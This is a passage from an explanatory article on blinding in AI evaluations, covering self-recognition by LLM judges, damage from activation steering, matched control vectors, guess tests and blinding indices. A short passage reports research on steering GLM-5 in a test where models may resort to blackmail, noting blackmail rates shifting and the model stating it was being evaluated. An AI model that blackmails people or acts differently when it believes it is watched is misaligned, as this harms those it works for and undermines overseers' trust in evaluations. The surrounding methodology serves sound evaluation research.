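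The paper scores the guesses by F1, which combines the share of a family's texts that the guesser identified with the share of its guesses for that family that were right. A perfect score is 1. On mathematics, news summaries and political questions, models were best at identifying their own family, scoring up to 0.37. They mostly scored below 0.1 on other families, though GPT's answers were easier to identify, with scores up to 0.33.

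Models that habitually answered with their own family's name would produce nearly the same elevated scores for that family that Choi and colleagues attribute to self-recognition. Two of the nine models were GPT models. If all nine supplied equally many texts, a guesser that always answered "GPT" would identify every GPT text and be right in two guesses out of nine, for an F1 of 0.36. Mistral had only one model, so always answering "Mistral" would give an F1 of 0.20, and that model's actual scores were 0.16 to 0.21. Many models also identified more than 90% of their own family's texts, as they would if they named their own family almost every time.

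*Know Thyself?* (2025) likewise found that when models had to identify which of ten models had written a text, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance.

These results no longer describe the strongest models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, with no list of candidates, no examples and no web access. The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 97.5% to 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but GPT-6.1 Sol did so for only 58.8% of the same texts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 28.7%.

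The three models that were best at identifying the source of a text described each developer's style in much the same terms. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and no comma before the "and" in a list; Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with piled-up adjectives, clichés and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. These explanations may not match how the models reached their answers, but several of the tells are small enough that a team preparing texts for a blinded study could easily leave them in.

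Fable 5.2 named the right developer for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight developers, and no other model did better. It named the exact model for 10.7% of all texts, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Familiarity with the older models seems to explain much of this. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts from the three oldest models and for none from the 2026 releases. Choi and colleagues had found that accuracy was 33.8% when the model that wrote the text was released before the guesser's training data ended, and 14.9% when it was released later. An LLM judge may therefore be able to tell that an answer came from Anthropic but not whether the old or the new Claude wrote it.

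Judges can also consistently mistake one model for another. The three best identifiers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models from Chinese developers, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that other developers trained models on Claude's outputs. A label effect depends on which model the judge believes wrote the text, so a Claude judge that favours text it believes is its own could favour Kimi K3's.

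All these experiments prompted the model to identify the author. A judge that only has to give a score from 1 to 10 may not do this, even if it is accurate when asked.

### Why classifier accuracy overstates what raters know

People also use less of the available information about which model wrote a text, and the gap is probably wider for them. On pairs of chat models, the *Idiosyncrasies* classifier scored between 97.2% and 99.9%, while the researchers themselves scored 60% to 70%, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

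The formula from the first section shows what this difference means for a comparison. With two equally large sets of answers, a rater who guesses correctly a share *a* of the time has

*p* − *q* = 2*a* − 1

so the bias from leakage is (2*a* − 1) × *L*. If suspicion costs an answer one point, a rater who is right 60% to 70% of the time shifts the comparison by 0.2 to 0.4 points. A rater as good as the classifier would shift it by at least 0.94. Putting the classifier's accuracy into the formula in place of the rater's would more than double the estimated bias.

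People do worse than the classifier, which was trained only to identify the source, using 10,000 labelled answers from each model. It can add up tiny differences, such as in the frequency of "the", across a whole answer. Raters are busy judging quality and get no feedback on their guesses about the source. Ordinary raters might also do worse than the researchers did, because the researchers had been studying these differences.

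But a classifier that fails doesn't prove that raters will fail too, because raters may have information that it lacks. They may know what the treatment usually does to a text, or see competing answers to the same question side by side. Such comparisons can help a lot. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to a prompt from the embedding of each answer, classification accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. The best possible classifier with the same information as the raters would do at least as well as any of them, but a classifier trained on single answers may do much worse than that.

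## What traces does steering leave, and which controls carry the same traces?

The tells in the previous section come from a model's normal way of writing. Steering adds other tells because it interferes with the model while it writes. Common *steering artifacts*, meaning side effects on the text other than the behaviour under study, include repeated sentences, off-topic answers and broken grammar.

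### How steering works and why it damages text

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the activation *h*. To steer the model, researchers need a direction *v*. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) built one for each concept from 100 pairs of short sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". They subtracted the activation at the last word of the sad sentence from the activation at the last word of the happy one, then averaged the 100 differences. This largely cancels out what the two sentences have in common and leaves a direction that runs from sad to happy.

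They then scaled *v* to a length of 1. While the model wrote, they replaced the activation at the chosen layers with

*h* + α*v*

at every new token. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers towards sadness instead. The same α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because activations vary in length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's own length, so that at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation.

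The later layers learned during training to process activations within a certain range. A large α pushes activations outside that range, and the text often becomes incoherent or repetitive. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) added three safeguards to its steering for this reason, including a penalty on repetition. The push also continues at every token, whether or not the concept fits there, which can make the answer drift from the question.

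Damage from steering can build up because the model reads its own earlier text as it writes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tested steered copies of one model in 20-turn conversations. Under the plain averaging method described above, the share of replies that an LLM judge found at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% in the first three turns to 13% in the last three, as the model fell into repetition loops. Under the paper's own method, the share fell from 98% to 83%. All replies stayed fluent when a system prompt introduced the same concepts. A steered model that seems normal in single answers may therefore be detectable in a long conversation.

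A steering vector can also pick up incidental features of the examples used to build it. In a test on ten concepts, the same researchers drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. The unfiltered vector then pointed largely towards that topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Its steering score fell by 46%, compared with only 12% for their own method, which filters out variation that the concept shares with other concepts. If a team's examples of honest answers are mostly about medicine, steered answers could keep drifting into medicine, and raters could recognise them by subject even if every sentence is fluent.

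### How much damage researchers have measured

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Differences this large would often reveal the condition in a blinded comparison of steering with prompting.

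However, these averages cover all of Bas and Novak's trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, so they probably include many settings that nobody would choose for a real experiment. The change in scores with strength is more useful. As strength increased, expression of the behaviour rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength, and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

Zeng and colleagues steered three models that generate both text and images, using a range of strengths for each that ended just past the point where outputs broke down. Text showed the intended concept most clearly at about 0.4 of the range. Fluency at that strength was still about three quarters of its unsteered level, but it collapsed at higher strengths. Other teams can't reuse 0.4 as a threshold, because it depends on how the researchers set the range. Still, a team that picks the strength with the largest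 effect may well pick one that already leaves a visible trace of steering. A lower strength would leak less but also produce a smaller effect to detect.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. They tried to introduce 60 concepts into the text of four models, each in a raw and an instruction-tuned version. When steering succeeded, fluency and instruction following dropped sharply, partly because the text became repetitive. Steering was also much less effective on the instruction-tuned versions. Teams usually want to study instruction-tuned models, so they may be tempted to steer harder and accept more damage.

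Macocco and colleagues also warn against checking for damage with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Endless repetition is easy to predict, so broken text can get a good score. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tracked fluency more closely. It takes almost no computation, and a team could compare it between conditions before any rater reads the outputs.

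Teams may be able to reduce the damage by steering fewer tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues applied the steering vector to each token with a fixed probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language. Steering towards fear or sadness needed about 70% of the tokens to keep over 75% of the effect. On a smaller Gemma model, repetition and perplexity rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. But the best steering strength rose as the share fell, which may cancel some of the benefit. The researchers used only automatic measures of quality, so human readers might not notice the improvement.

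People notice less damage than these scores suggest, at least when the strength is well chosen. In the human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, 23 people rated 296 responses from four steering methods and an unsteered model, with each method at its best settings. They gave 77% of the responses full marks for fluency. About a fifth of the responses came from the unsteered model, so at least 71% of the steered ones must have received full marks. An LLM judge gave most responses the middle score, partly because it penalized responses more than people did when a length limit cut them off mid-sentence.

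The human raters still rated the untouched model's response more fluent than that of the researchers' own steering method on 33% of the questions both answered, and more relevant on 41%. Most steered answers in such a study would not look broken, but a rater who reads many of them would see enough flawed ones to learn the pattern.

### Limiting what raters can do with the tell

Raters who know what steering does to text are the most likely to use this pattern. Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 outputs themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. They specialise in steering, so they could have recognised repetitive outputs as steered. They used the scores to check an LLM judge rather than to rank the methods, so any bias would have mattered less than in a main comparison.

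The order in which raters see information can limit the harm. The human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* split each rating into three screens:

1. The rater saw only the response and scored its fluency.
2. The user's instruction appeared, and the rater scored whether the response was on topic.
3. The name of the concept appeared, and the rater scored how strongly the response expressed it.

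Raters could not go back to change an earlier score. Suppose the instruction asked for a cake recipe, the concept was fishing, and the response described a day on a lake. On the first screen, the rater sees only a well-written text about fishing and scores its fluency. That score is final by the time the rater learns on the second screen that the text is off topic, and on the third that fishing was the target. If the rater had seen all three screens at once, a rater who recognised a forced insertion might have marked down the writing as well.

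The staging protects each score only from the screens that come after it. By the third screen, the rater has seen every repetition and has probably formed an opinion of the response, which could affect the concept score. That score is usually the main result, so the staging best protects the secondary scores. The researchers avoided this problem with their LLM judge by asking for each score in a separate call that contained none of the others. A study with enough human raters could do the same by giving each score to a different group.

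Each person rated 17 or 18 responses. After the first, they knew that a concept would appear at the end, so they could start guessing it on the first screen. The researchers made comparison harder by never showing anyone two responses to the same instruction. They also rewrote the raters' instructions for the concept score, because raters had tended to penalise concepts that seemed out of place, which this kind of steering produces.

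Zeng and colleagues used a different design, in which recognising the steered text gives the judge no advantage. They showed an LLM judge a steered and an unsteered output in random order and asked which showed more of a quality, which they picked at random from the concept's two ends. If they had steered towards happiness, the judge might have to pick either the happier text or the sadder one, and the unsteered text would be the right answer when asked for the sadder one. A judge that always picked the text that looked steered would be right only half the time. This works for concepts with two clear opposites and for questions that compare two texts. It would not help if raters scored a single answer for honesty from 1 to 10.

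### What a matched control has to do

The designs above leave the steering artifacts in only one condition, whereas a matched control puts them in both. Drug trials do this with an *active placebo*, a substance that causes noticeable side effects but does not treat the illness. For example, some trials of older antidepressants, which dry the mouth, used atropine as the placebo because it also dries the mouth.

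With an active placebo, patients still guess that they received the drug, but they are about equally likely to do so in both groups. In the first section's example, raters suspected steering in 70 of the 100 steered answers and 30 of the untouched ones, which shifted the comparison by 0.4 points. If the untouched answers were replaced with a control in which raters suspected 65, the shift would be 0.05 points. A matched control also reduces the direct effect of a tell on the comparison, since raters who dislike repetition will mark down both sets.

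An active placebo can fail because its side effects are weaker than the drug's or of a different kind, or because it also affects the illness. Controls for steering can fail in the same ways.

### Random vectors and equal length

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of any particular concept, so it should carry very little of the intended effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that the cosine similarities between 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B and the steering vector clustered around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.014.

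But vectors of equal length need not do equal damage, because a model's output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues approximate the change in the output, for small pushes, as

½ *c*² (*v*ᵀ*Fv*)

Here *c* is the strength and *F* is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose the term in brackets is four times as large for the honesty vector as for a random one. At equal length, the random vector then changes the output only a quarter as much. Its text may look almost unchanged, so raters could still pick out the honesty-steered answers. The random vector would need twice the strength to produce the same change.

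### Matching the change in the output

SteerCheck sets the strength by the change in the output instead of the length of the vector. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *p*′(*x*)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *x*, where *p* is the unsteered model's probability for a token and *p*′ is the steered model's. It is zero when steering doesn't change these probabilities. If the model had only two words to choose from, a shift from 50–50 to 71–29 would give a divergence of about 0.10.

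Luo and colleagues measured the divergence over 16 tokens on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. For each vector, real or control, they searched for the strength that brought the divergence to between 0.09 and 0.11. The search never used the behaviour scores, so nobody could tune a control to make the real vector look good.

One experiment used a steering vector meant to make a model less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The vector shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers by 4.23. Random vectors of the same size shifted it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and none of the 320 matched the real vector. Comparing the steered model only with an untouched one would have shown an effect of the right kind, but it would have led researchers to credit the concept with all of it, including the part that random vectors also produce.

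Luo and colleagues designed SteerCheck to test whether an effect is specific to a vector. A match on KL divergence does not guarantee that raters will see equal damage, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change but not in what way. At the same divergence, one vector could produce repetition and another odd word choices, and raters could tell the two sets of outputs apart. Sixteen tokens are also too few to catch a loop that starts in the third paragraph, and a vector that does little on neutral prompts may do more on the study's questions.

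A team that mainly wants to keep raters from telling the conditions apart could instead raise the control's strength until its answers have the same average length, type-token ratio and fluency score as the steered ones. The control might then change the output by a different amount overall, so comparing against it would give weaker evidence that an effect is specific to the concept. A guess test can show whether either kind of match worked.

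### Vectors with an unrelated meaning

Random vectors may damage text differently from vectors built from real sentences, so another control is a vector built by the same method from sentences about something irrelevant. Zeng and colleagues used such vectors to check a suspected artifact. When they applied a vector for low image resolution to text, the model wrote shorter answers. Other steering vectors shortened the text much less or not at all, so the shortening was probably specific to the resolution vector.

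A vector with an irrelevant meaning can still affect the behaviour under study. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of a post by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the team tried to suppress the open model GLM-5's awareness of being evaluated by steering it in a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. As a control, they built a vector from two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. This vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vector meant to affect evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often stated that it was being evaluated.

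This account is second-hand, so its details should be treated with caution. But if it is right, a single unrelated vector is a risky control, because steering towards the top shelf would produce an unusually well-behaved control and steering towards the bottom shelf would produce an unusually bad one. The general finding is plausible, since the random vectors in SteerCheck also changed behaviour despite having no meaning.

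The remedy is to use many control vectors and rank the real vector's effect among theirs. If none of *B* control vectors has as large an effect as the real one, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), the smallest possible, so a team needs at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. This is easy when a program computes the score, as in SteerCheck. People cannot read hundreds of sets of answers, but a rating study could draw its control answers from a dozen vectors instead of one, so that a single unusual vector doesn't determine the result.

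### Controls that contain some of the treatment

A control can also be too similar to the treatment. One way to build a closely matched vector is to take the same sentence pairs and randomly choose which sentence in each pair counts as positive. This keeps the topics, style and method of construction but should scramble the concept. Luo and colleagues built 320 such vectors and matched them on KL divergence.

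The scrambling often failed to remove the concept, and a quarter of the coin-flip vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Using more pairs would not necessarily lower the similarity, because the vector's component along the concept and its total length shrink together. The coin-flip vectors that stayed close to the real one also had similar effects. The table pools the coin-flip vectors, the random vectors and a third set of controls, and shows their average effect as a fraction of the real vector's.

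| Cosine similarity with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A control vector with a similarity of only 0.30 to the real one had almost three quarters of its effect. Using such a control makes the treatment look weaker than it is, as a placebo containing some of the drug would. Four of the coin-flip vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had similarities above 0.80. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities for any control of this kind, which takes one line of algebra and no further use of the model. A rating study could go further and use only the vectors with similarities near zero.

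The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing their main results. Other vectors may give a different curve, but a team can compute the similarities for its own controls before collecting any ratings.

### Reversing the vector or the question

Subtracting the steering vector instead of adding it gives a control with the same length and source material. In SteerCheck, the reversed vector shifted the score by −3.90, compared with +4.23 for the original. If the two vectors have the same side effect and opposite intended effects, half the sum of the two shifts estimates the side effect, at about 0.17. The estimate from the random vectors is 1.12. The estimates differ because the side effect depends on the direction of steering, so a team can't measure "damage from steering" once and subtract it from every result.

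A reversed vector also changes the model's behaviour substantially. Raters who compare more honest answers with less honest ones may see similar damage in both, but the comparison measures the difference between two treatments, not how either differs from normal behaviour. This makes it better for testing whether a vector controls honesty at all than for measuring how much honesty it adds.

No control vector can show whether steering has the intended effect. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested steering on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two measures, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which a team studying sycophancy might have reported as a success. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. The steered models had apparently become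 more inclined to contradict the user, whether or not the user was right. Raters who saw only the prompts with mistaken users could have scored this as honesty.

The controls differ in what they make equal:

| Control | What it equalises | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Model and questions | All side effects of steering |
| Random vector, equal length | Size of the push | Sensitivity of the output; kind of damage |
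| Unrelated meaningful vector | Method of construction | Possible effects on the behaviour under study |
| Coin-flip vector | Source sentences and method of construction | May contain much of the intended effect |
| Reversed vector | Length and source sentences | Has an effect of its own, in the opposite direction |
| Any vector matched on KL divergence | Size of the change in the output on neutral prompts | Kind of damage; damage later in the text or on other prompts |

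Matching on KL divergence sets the steering strength, so a team can use it with any of the vectors in the table. For a rating study, a reasonable choice would be several random or unrelated vectors with similarities near zero, each matched on the change in the output and then checked for visible damage. Including the untouched model as a third condition would also help, because the difference in ratings between it and the control shows how much the side effects alone move the ratings.

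### Controls for prompts and fine-tuning

The same logic applies to treatments other than steering. Suppose a team adds a 200-word system prompt that asks for honesty and compares the answers with those given without a system prompt. The long prompt may change the length, formality or structure of the answers regardless of what it asks for. A matched control would be a 200-word prompt with the same tone and layout but instructions unrelated to honesty, such as how to write dates. As with the book vector, the team is assuming that the control is unrelated to honesty, so several different control prompts are safer than one.

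The control for fine-tuning is a copy of the model trained for the same amount on neutral data. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned models for 30 steps on 400 sentences about each concept, all written by one language model. A matched control could train for 30 steps on 400 sentences drawn from the other concepts. Both copies would pick up the writing style of the model that wrote the sentences and the habit of producing short descriptive sentences, but only one would have trained specifically on the concept.

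The neutral data should come from the same author as the treatment data, because fine-tuned models take on the style of their training examples. A team could have one model write both sets from the same questions and include the honest behaviour only in the treatment data.

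## How is a guess test run and scored?

A guess test shows whether a matched control, or anything else meant to hide the condition, worked on actual raters. Scoring it starts from a table of counts, shown here for the first section's example:

| | Guessed "steered" | Guessed "untouched" |
|---|---|---|
| Steered answers | 70 | 30 |
| Untouched answers | 30 | 70 |

The method comes from medicine, although few medical researchers use it. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (Kolahi, Bang and Park, 2009) cites one survey in which 31 of 1,599 trials reported a test of blinding and another in which 15 of 191 did.

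### What to ask

Guessers should have the same information as raters. If raters score one answer at a time, guessers should guess from one answer at a time. If raters compare two answers side by side, guessers should see both and guess which is which. A side-by-side guess counts once, not twice, because correctly identifying one answer also identifies the other.

Asking raters "Did the steered model write this answer?" also tells them what the study compares, which they may not have known. It helps to start with an open question about whether they noticed different kinds of answers and how those kinds differed. Their replies show what they had noticed before anyone mentioned steering.

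Researchers disagree about whether to allow "don't know" as an answer. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, argue against it, using data from their own heart trial. Patients in that trial have a real or sham procedure and guess straight afterwards which one it was. At one hospital 8 of 28 patients (29%) answered "don't know", and at another 52 of 72 (72%) did. Both hospitals asked the same question, so they conclude that the answer depends heavily on how staff and patients interact. They would make everyone choose, because they expect people with no idea to pick at random. They concede that some people may refuse to answer, which leaves gaps in the data.

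People who answer "don't know" may also have a suspicion they would rather not voice. One check is to ask them for their best guess anyway. Kolahi and colleagues re-analysed a trial of cholesterol medication in which 253 people first answered "don't know". When the researchers asked again, 246 of them guessed and 124 were right, almost exactly half, as expected if they really didn't know.

*A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* (Boulind, Avery and colleagues, 2011) reports a less reassuring result from 26 surgical patients. Replacing "don't know" answers with forced guesses moved the Bang index, which is zero when right and wrong guesses balance, from 0.15 to 0.38 in one arm and from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. But each arm had only 13 patients, so one patient switching from a wrong guess to a right one would move the index by 0.15. The percentage of correct guesses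 reported for the second arm also doesn't match its final index. The cholesterol trial is much better evidence, though raters of AI outputs may not be as candid.

For AI evaluations, the best format is probably a required guess followed by a confidence rating, with "pure guess" as the lowest level. Everyone then gives an answer, and the team can still count pure guesses as "don't know" if their blinding index needs that category.

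Confidence ratings also help to locate a leak. If raters identify the condition 60% of the time, one output in five may reveal it completely while the rest reveal nothing, or every output may contain a faint clue. In the first case, raters should be very confident about a few outputs and nearly always right about them. The team could then read those outputs and look for what reveals the condition.

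However, a team shouldn't require confidence before it counts a guess as a sign of leakage, because a moderate suspicion can still affect a score. In *Safety of low-intensity repetitive transcranial magneTic brAin stimUlation*, the protocol for a trial in people with multiple sclerosis, patients rate their certainty on a touchscreen slider. Blinding fails if more than 60% of the sham group both identify their group and put their certainty in the top quarter of the scale. Under this rule, a trial could pass even if nearly everyone guessed correctly, as long as they were only moderately sure.

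Raters should also give reasons for their guesses. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* studied a minor procedure on the lining of the womb. Among women who correctly guessed that they had received the real procedure and gave a reason, 64% cited pain. Similarly, if most raters say "it repeats itself", the team knows to look for repetition. But raters may misjudge what they know. Petroff and colleagues found that some patients described guesses and improbable readings of signals as definite information. If raters cite length, the team should check whether their guesses are less accurate when the answers are of similar length.

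### When to ask

Medical researchers disagree about when to ask for guesses because a treatment's effects can influence later ones. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* randomly assigned women to guess either soon after the procedure or at the end of the three-month study. The Bang index for the real procedure was 0.60 among the early guessers and 0.41 among the late ones. For the sham, it was 0.19 and 0.27, respectively. Of the 113 women who guessed at both times, 85 gave the same answer. But all nine women in the late group who became pregnant after the real procedure guessed that they had received it, compared with about half of those who did not become pregnant. The trials found no evidence that scratching helped women conceive.

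The timing of a guess test matters because raters keep learning during the evaluation. A rater who notices nothing in the first ten answers may easily recognise steering by the hundredth, which a test on only the first few answers would miss.

Asking raters to guess the condition after every output records what they believed at the time of each rating. The score must be final before the question is asked, or the question could influence it. Even then, the question may prompt raters to look for clues to the condition in the next output. Kolahi and colleagues raise the same concern about clinical trials, where repeated questioning can draw attention to the blinding and help break it.

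Asking for guesses after all the scores are in avoids this problem, but by then raters won't remember what they thought of individual outputs. The team can show them a random sample of the outputs again and ask for guesses on those. These guesses reflect what raters could tell by the end, which probably overstates what they knew at the start.

If there are enough raters, the team can randomly assign half of them to guess after every output and the rest to guess only at the end. Any systematic difference between the two groups' scores would show that guessing after every output had affected the ratings. An LLM judge is easier to test because the team can ask for the guess in a separate call that doesn't affect the score.

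A team can also run a guess test before the study, as Kolahi and colleagues recommend, by asking independent volunteers to try to tell the treatments apart. For AI outputs, this might take an afternoon, and if the volunteers succeeded, the team could still change the control or the formatting.

### The James, Bang and Simple indices

A blinding index reduces the table of guesses to one or two numbers. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the three indices in use.

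The *Bang index* (2004) gives a separate value for each condition:

Bang = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

"All answers" includes "don't know". In the steering example, the index is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4 for each condition. It is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong.

The *Simple index* (2024) looks at a single guess, such as "steered", and compares how often raters made it in the two conditions:

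Simple = *p* − *q*

The Simple index is the *p* − *q* in the first section's formula for bias, so multiplying it by the label effect *L* estimates how far leakage has shifted the comparison. In the example, the index is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The *James index* (1996) measures how often people fail to identify the condition, so higher values mean better blinding:

James = [1 + *d* + (1 − *d*)(*O* − *E*)/*E*] / 2

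In this formula, *d* is the share of "don't know" answers, *O* is the share of actual guesses that were wrong, and *E* is the share that would be wrong if guesses had nothing to do with the condition. The original definition gives a weight of 0 to a right guess, 0.5 to a wrong one and 1 to "don't know", but with two conditions the 0.5 cancels out. The formula then simplifies to

James = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *O*/(2*E*)

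When *E* is close to one half, the James index is roughly the combined share of "don't know" answers and wrong guesses. *Participant Blinding and Gastrointestinal Illness in a Randomized, Controlled Trial* (Colford, Rees and colleagues, 2002) reports a test of whether people could tell a real water filter from a sham one. Of 145 people, 48 didn't know and 42 guessed wrong, a combined 62%, and the index was 0.64. In the steering example, the index is 0.3.

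| | James | Bang | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | One | One per condition | One |
| Range | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Every guess right | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Ideal value | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Customary cutoff for a good blind | Above 0.5 | Within ±0.2, or ±0.3 | None yet |

The cutoffs are conventions. *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, by the statistician the Bang index is named after, describes 0.2 as an ad hoc threshold. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic adjustments, uses a looser 0.3. If nobody answers "don't know", a Bang index of 0.2 means that 60% of guesses were right, and 0.3 means 65%.

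### Where the indices disagree

Petroff and colleagues built artificial tables to show how the indices can conflict. Each cell in the first two columns lists how many raters guessed A, guessed B and answered "don't know". The Simple index has two columns because Muñoz Laguna and colleagues leave out the "don't know" answers, while Petroff and colleagues suggest splitting them equally between the two guesses.

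| Outputs from A | Outputs from B | James | Bang (A, B) | Simple, guesses only | Simple, unsure split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 | 1 | 0, 0 | – | 0 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 1 | −1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 0, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 15, 0, 85 | 0, 15, 85 | 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 50, 17, 0 | 25, 8, 0 | 0.51 | 0.49, −0.52 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

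The James index is 0.5 when all raters guess at chance, which means the blind held for everyone. It is also 0.5 when half the raters correctly identify the condition and the other half don't know, which means the blind failed for half of them. The index reaches its ideal value of 1 when every guess is wrong, even though raters who are always wrong can tell the conditions apart perfectly and have only swapped the labels.

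The 0.5 cutoff therefore works poorly for a test with compulsory guesses. Perfectly blinded studies would average about 0.5 on the James index, so roughly half of them would fall below the cutoff by chance. But a study with many "don't know" answers can pass easily even if every guess was right, as in the fifth row.

The last row shows a weakness of the Bang index. Raters guessed A for about three quarters of the outputs from each condition, so their guesses contained almost no information about the source. Yet the index is 0.49 for A and −0.52 for B, as if the blind had failed badly in both. The index assumes that uninformed raters choose A and B equally often, but they may choose A more often if they know more outputs came from A or think A is more likely.

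Medical researchers call one version of this pattern *wishful thinking*, because patients tend to believe they got the real treatment. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients given the real treatment guessed "real", but so did 19 of the 21 given a sham. The Bang index was 1 for the real treatment and −0.81 for the sham, and the Simple index was only 0.10. Something similar could easily happen in an AI evaluation if raters suspect that a chatbot wrote everything, and suspicion spread this evenly would hardly affect the comparison.

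The Simple index with unsure answers split is therefore the most useful single number for comparing two conditions. It equals the average of the two Bang indices, which are worth reporting separately too because they show whether raters leaned towards one answer. Publishing the full table of counts is best, because readers can calculate any index from it.

### A worked example: heart scans traced by AI

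*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) includes one of the largest guess tests in an evaluation of AI. The task was to measure the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. For each of 3,495 ultrasound studies, either an AI system or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound) made the initial assessment by tracing the ventricle's outline. A cardiologist then reviewed the tracing and corrected it if necessary.

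The researchers tried to make the AI's tracings look like the sonographers'. The AI could trace every heartbeat in a video, but the cardiologists saw only one traced beat, as they would from a sonographer. After reviewing each study, the cardiologist guessed whether the AI or a sonographer had made the initial assessment, or said they couldn't tell.

| Initial assessment | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure | Total |
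|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 1,755 |

The Bang indices are

AI: (557 − 427)/1,740 = 0.075

Sonographer: (573 − 418)/1,755 = 0.088

The paper's text gives the same two values but appears to swap them, assigning 0.075 to the sonographer group and 0.088 to the AI group. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, who obtained the counts from the trial's researchers, also get the lower value for the AI group. The swap doesn't change the conclusion, since both values are well inside ±0.2.

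The Simple index is 557/984 − 418/991 = 0.14 among the cardiologists' actual guesses, and 935/1,740 − 800/1,755 = 0.08 with the unsure answers split evenly. The lower figure is the right one for estimating bias across the whole trial because it includes the studies where the cardiologist had no definite belief. The James index is 0.68, which also passes its cutoff.

The cardiologists still did better than chance. They got 1,130 of 1,975 guesses right, or 57%. Because the researchers had assigned the studies at random, pure guessing would have produced about 988 right answers, with a standard deviation of 22. The actual number is more than six standard deviations higher, so the leak is almost certainly real, although it is small.

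The trial also gives a rough idea of how much this leak mattered. When the AI had made the initial assessment, cardiologists changed the result by an average of 3.64 percentage points if they thought it was the AI's and 3.38 if they thought it was a sonographer's. When a sonographer had made it, the averages were 3.82 and 4.00. The cardiologists' belief about the source was therefore associated with a difference of at most 0.26 points. Multiplying that by the Simple index of 0.08 gives a bias of about 0.02 points, compared with the AI's measured advantage of 0.97 points.

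This estimate assumes that belief caused the difference. But the cardiologists guessed after making their corrections, so a large correction may instead have shaped the guess. The same caution applies to the finding that the AI's advantage was largest in the studies where the cardiologist was unsure (1.85 points of change against 3.56).

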